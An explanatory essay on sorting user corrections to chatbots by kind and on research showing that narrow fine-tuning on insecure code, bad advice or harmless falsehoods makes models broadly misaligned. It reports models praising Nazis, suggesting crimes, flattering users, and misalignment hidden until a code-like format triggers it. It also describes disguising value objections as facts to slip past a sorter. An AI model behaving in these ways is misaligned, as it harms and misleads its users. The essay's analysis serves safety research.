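When one of the last speakers of a language reports that a word is an insult, other speakers can confirm what the word means. They can't settle whether a chatbot should ever use insults. That depends on the model's values, the standing dispositions that shape its conduct across tasks, such as what it refuses and how honest it is. To teach a model the meaning of a word without changing its values, a developer could sort corrections by what they are about and handle each kind separately:

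| What the correction is about | Example | What could settle it | Where it would go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | "Amundsen arrived in 1911" | A reliable source | Fact-checking, then training |
| The handling of a task | "You left out half the table" | A test of whether the output does the job | Task tests, then training |
| One user's taste | "Shorter, please" | That user's word | That user's settings or memory |
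| The model's values | "You shouldn't refuse this to adults" | Only people's judgement | A public written standard |

Under this proposal to separate kinds of correction, somebody who fixes a date couldn't also change how honest a model is. The proposal assumes that people or software can tell the four kinds of correction apart, and that there is a suitable process for each. It also assumes that training on one kind doesn't affect the others, but experiments since 2025 have cast serious doubt on that.

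### Corrections that are hard to sort

A correction to a casualty figure can raise a question of values as well as fact. If a user says that 12,000 people died in a battle and the model gives 8,000, both may be right, because one source counts soldiers killed in the fighting and another includes those who died later of wounds or disease. A reviewer can check what each source counted and over what period, but that doesn't settle which figure should come first in an answer, and the choice may favour one side in the war. The developer can accept "this archive gives 12,000, including later deaths" as a fact, and use a general rule to decide whether the model should give both figures.

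A complaint that a refusal was wrong could be almost any kind of correction. If a programmer asks how to kill a child process and the model refuses because it treats the request as violent, it has misunderstood the task. If it refuses because it has the wrong legal age for buying fireworks, the error is factual. But if it understood the request and followed its developer's rules, the user is objecting to the rules. A reviewer can often tell an error from an objection to the rules by checking whether the developer's written standard already allows the answer.

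The meaning of a demand for "balance" depends on what the user thinks is missing. An answer about the race to the South Pole that omits Scott's scientific work may only need another fact. An answer that argues only Amundsen's case when the user asked for both has failed at the task. Someone who wants equal space for the claim that vaccines cause autism is asking the model to treat weak evidence like strong evidence. Training on that correction could make the model less honest on many subjects besides vaccines.

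Sorting will therefore be unreliable. Liu and colleagues' researchers sometimes disagreed even about what type of complaint a message was, and sorting by subject matter is probably no easier. People can also disguise an objection to a model's values as a correction of fact, for example by writing that "research shows adults never need warnings". If a sorter lets through 5% of such disguises, someone who submits 20 independent versions gets at least one through with a probability of

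$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Checking against sources would still stop many of these. When it is unclear whether a correction concerns facts or values, the developer should use the slower process for values. This may delay a factual correction, but an objection to the model's values that enters training as a fact changes the model for everyone. Reviewers should look for dangerous errors before sorting any corrections, because those errors can't wait.

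### A process for each kind

Corrections about facts and tasks can be checked against sources and tests, as earlier sections described. Corrections about taste are harder to check this way. A request for shorter answers, for example, belongs in the user's own settings. But some methods of adapting a model to one user, such as the one by Kleine Buening and colleagues, change the model's weights, so each user would need a separate version of the model.

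Personal settings can also affect a model's values. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. A user's saved notes might amount to "always agree with me", so the developer has to decide what a setting may change. It seems reasonable to let settings change the model's tone but not its honesty.

A company can set its model's values by writing a standard for how the model should behave, publishing it and training the model to follow it. Users' objections then go to the people who maintain the standard. But a written standard has no effect on how the model behaves unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's standard already discouraged sycophancy when user ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic.

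### Narrow training can change general conduct

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers included no warning. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

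Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that wrong advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one to each question. They then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 questions, mostly about other subjects. The copies trained on correct answers behaved normally. One trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage on average than obviously wrong ones, so harmful corrections may be hard to catch by eye.

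Wang and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. During its first training on general text, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains and sarcastic advisers. Wrong advice is more typical of those characters, so training on it strengthens them, and the model then behaves badly on other subjects too. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Amplifying it made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in copies that had become misaligned reduced the misalignment.

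#### False facts with no harmful content

Bad medical advice is harmful in itself, while most false corrections are about things like dates. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on harmless falsehoods can also make a model misaligned. They collected wrong answers to questions about maths, trivia, cooking and sports, and sorted them into five levels of wrongness. In the trivia set, for example, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one at the highest level has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level. Among the copies trained on wrong maths answers, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst, with little loss of general ability.

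They then trained copies of the model on questions and answers that asserted a false version of a single fact, using 12 facts for which the model strongly favoured the true version. After training, every copy stated the false version. But in some copies, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) still rated the true version as more likely. The more strongly the probe favoured the true version, the more misaligned the copy was on unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another.

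Misalignment also depended on how the training data presented the falsehood. In one version, the model that wrote the training answers was instructed to assert the false fact and never admit it was false. In another, it was given a coherent story in which the fact was true. The story led to less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, apparently because the trained model's internal activity also shifted towards the falsehood. The story therefore did less harm to the model's general behaviour but embedded the false fact more deeply.

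Ordinary safety filters would not have stopped this data. One flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset and another at most 1.2%, although both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

After training on the matched datasets of true facts, the model's conduct stayed at its normal level. This is the best evidence for the separation proposal, because it suggests that checking facts also protects values. But those facts already matched what the model had learned. The corrections a developer most needs are true ones that contradict what the model has learned, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish such a correction from a falsehood. They did not test corrections of this kind, or facts about events after the model's training data ends. If their explanation is right, the developer should train on the evidence for a surprising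 correction as well as the answer, then check that the model's internal activity has changed along with its answers.

#### How often it happens

Other teams have reproduced the effect in several models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on incorrect advice about cars, careers or education. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found a similar rate for a much larger model after training on risky financial advice.

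A real update would contain mostly good data, which weakens the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers mixed ordinary chats into three kinds of bad advice and trained two models on each mixture. Only one of the six resulting models was clearly misaligned. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that good data can hide the problem without removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model behaved well on the standard questions, but not when instructed to format its answers like code.

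| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Maths answers, from mildly to absurdly wrong | 4% to over 60% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Wrong car, career or education advice | Over 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Risky financial advice | 40.7% (0% before) |
| Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Three kinds of bad advice, each mixed with ordinary chats | 18% in one case, negligible in five |
| GPT-4o | 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chats | Under 0.4% on standard questions, 22.3% with a code-like format |

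The rates are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different questions and judges.

Extra weight on corrections would undo some of the dilution. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong health advice, they saw mild misalignment once 25% of the answers were wrong. As a rough comparison, if each wrong answer counted 20 times as much as a right one, wrong answers would have 25% of the total weight with only 1.6% of the records.

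The form of the data seems to matter as well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents did. User corrections may be safer because people write them, but a developer who has a model turn each correction into practice questions would lose that advantage.

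Even training a model on matters of taste may change its values. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses unpopular aesthetic preferences, alongside bad medical and financial advice, as training data that makes models misaligned. This is another reason to keep one user's preferences out of the weights that all users share.

#### Undoing the damage

Early results on repairing misaligned models were encouraging. Wang and colleagues further trained the GPT-4o copy that had been trained on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Training it instead on the same amount of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the share to 0.5%.

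Later work suggests that such repairs can be shallower than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and resisted a second attempt to misalign it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the team made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared. They studied only one model, so their result is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the earlier one.

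Dubiński and colleagues also tried to repair GPT-4o with 10,000 ordinary helpful examples after training it on insecure code. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Under the code-like format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate on standard questions. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but 8.7% of its replies to a user who felt bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

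A developer who has trained a model on bad medical corrections should therefore test its general conduct in medical conversations as well as on the usual questions. Returning to a checkpoint from before the bad corrections is safer than further training to undo their effects.

Training on facts therefore does not always leave values alone. The claim that it does is most plausible for true corrections that the model comes to treat as true. A developer can avoid relying on this claim by keeping some corrections out of the weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that learn from feedback after each task through a memory system, while their weights stay fixed. False entries in that memory can still do harm, as Koh and colleagues showed with instruction files, but the developer can find and delete them.

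### Who may change the values

If users' corrections shouldn't change a model's values, someone else has to decide those values, and at present that is mostly the developer. OpenAI, for example, describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises it around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, and users direct the model's work within them.

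Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how they should behave. All other training is supposed to be consistent with it. If a batch of user corrections pushed Claude towards flattery, for example, the constitution would give Anthropic a reason to reject the batch, however many users had contributed.

Both companies expect to revise these documents. OpenAI describes a process for changing individual parts of the Spec in response to deployment and feedback. So users' objections can still influence the documents, but only after someone at the company turns them into a proposal.

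#### Asking the public

Developers and researchers have also tried to collect public views more systematically. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an early attempt. Members of the public contributed to a constitution through an online discussion platform, and researchers trained a model to follow it.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Demands for balance often concern the same subjects.

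The 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. The model that did the ranking was trained on human preferences, so it may have agreed with people for reasons unrelated to the Spec's text. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and it did not ask participants whether they approved of the changes it drew from their answers. It adopted some of those changes, postponed others and rejected the rest, so in Coyne's terms the participants provided evidence but had no authority. OpenAI says that changes to the most fundamental rules are less likely to succeed.

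Other projects work with several companies. CIP's *Democracy and AI* describes Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations that began in February 2025, and Weval, which turns public priorities into tests that developers can run on their models. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a 2026 forum where members of the public discuss AI agents, with AI companies taking part. These exercises avoid one flaw of feedback buttons because the organisers can seek out people who would never click one.

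#### Protection or insulation?

The argument for keeping users' corrections from changing values is that the other safeguards work poorly for values. Nobody can cite a source to show that a value is false, careful reviewers still disagree about values, and a small group that cares intensely can submit far more objections than everyone else. Users may also reward conduct that harms them, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. A published standard at least makes intended changes visible, because anyone can compare the old text with the new.

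Critics reply that the same arrangement shields developers from the people their models affect. A company can label any unwelcome complaint a question of values and leave it unanswered. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, accepts that it is too early to make the constitution hard to amend, but objects that it doesn't specify who is in charge of changes or who must approve them. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic considers the text inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version people could use.

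Both sides have a point, because they worry about different groups. A written standard protects a model's values from a few determined users but not from the few people who control the text. Croatian Wikipedia had rules and reviewers, but the people in charge were the problem. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a People's AI Constitution Council as a more democratic approach. To answer the critics, such a council would need some power over the text, and that power would make it a target for capture.

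As a more modest step, developers could publish how many objections they receive to each part of a standard and reply to the most common ones. This would make complaints harder to ignore without letting a campaign rewrite the model.

### xAI's call for "divisive facts"

In June 2025, a user of X asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, about political violence. Grok answered that more of it had come from the right than the left since 2016 and cited government data, according to Gold's *Elon Musk isn't happy with his AI chatbot*. Gizmodo reported that the answer also said precise attribution was contentious because definitions of violence vary. Musk replied that the answer was "objectively false".

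Musk's objection was a user correction that was hard to sort for the same reason as a disputed casualty figure. A reviewer could have checked the cited data, made sure the answer stated which definition it used, and left the choice between definitions to a general rule. Musk instead announced that a new version of Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and that xAI would retrain on the result, as Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported. He also asked X users for "divisive facts" to use in training, which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

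Many people replied with falsehoods. PolitiFact found claims that second-hand smoke exposure isn't real and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Fact-checking could have removed these, but true statements chosen because they divide people can still bias a model, just as the kettle company's true corrections would. The call asked for divisive claims, whereas bridging would favour claims that people on both sides accept.

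In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. It had been told to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims, according to Keegan in *Musk’s Grok spews antisemitic posts after “improvement”*. The change was soon reversed. The posts are therefore evidence about a written instruction, not about what training on the public's replies would have done.

xAI was more open than its competitors in that anyone could reply in public. But it decided to retrain the model after an objection from one person, Musk, who owned the company. Limits on each user's share of influence don't protect against an owner. A published standard wouldn't have stopped Musk either, but outsiders could have judged the new version against it.

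### Three corrections from start to finish

A user tells the chatbot that Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911, not 1912. The stored conversation shows that the model gave 1912 without the user suggesting it, so the error is real. Once a reviewer finds the date in a good reference book, no panel of further reviewers is needed. If fifty accounts send the same correction, the developer counts it as one claim.

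Because a source supports the date, the developer can give the correction full weight even if it is the user's first. The developer adds it to the training set as a short explanation that also gives the date of Scott's arrival, January 1912, so that the model is less likely to confuse the two. Before release, the developer tests the new version on both dates and on its general behavior.

A chatbot tells someone with rheumatoid arthritis to take 10 milligrams of methotrexate a day. A user with a three-day-old account, who claims to be a pharmacist, objects that the dose should be taken weekly. The developer can't confirm the user's profession and doesn't need to. Taking methotrexate daily by mistake can be fatal, so the developer reviews the report first.

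A specialist checks the official prescribing information and finds that the user is right about methotrexate for arthritis, but that some cancer treatments use it on other schedules. Training on "methotrexate is weekly" could therefore create a new error. A second specialist, who hasn't seen the first verdict, reaches the same conclusion, and the developer immediately adds a warning to the system prompt.

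An unverified claim from a new account would have had almost no weight in training, but the specialists' evidence now supports this one. The developer adds text the specialists wrote to the training set, with the disease named each time. The developer also checks for the same mistake with other weekly drugs and tests how the new version behaves in medical conversations, where any side effects of bad medical data would be most likely to appear.

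A user asks how to open a locked filing cabinet, and the chatbot refuses. The user says the refusal was wrong because they bought the cabinet second-hand without a key. The developer keeps the whole conversation, since an earlier message might mention that the cabinet belongs to a colleague. None does, but nobody can verify the purchase.

Three reviewers separately answer "Does our written standard allow this?" They aren't asked whether they would have helped, because that would measure their own values. If all three find that the standard allows it, the refusal was a mistake in handling the task. The developer can then train the model on a helpful answer, along with similar requests it should still refuse, so that the model doesn't just learn to refuse less. The correction gets ordinary weight, and the developer caps how much any one person can contribute on the subject.

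If the reviewers find that the standard forbids the answer, or can't agree on what the standard means, the objection goes to the people who maintain the standard instead of into training. They count it with similar objections, once per person. A hundred objections might persuade them to look at the rule sooner, but the rule changes only if they rewrite it and publish the new text. The user gets a short reply that names the rule and explains how to challenge it.
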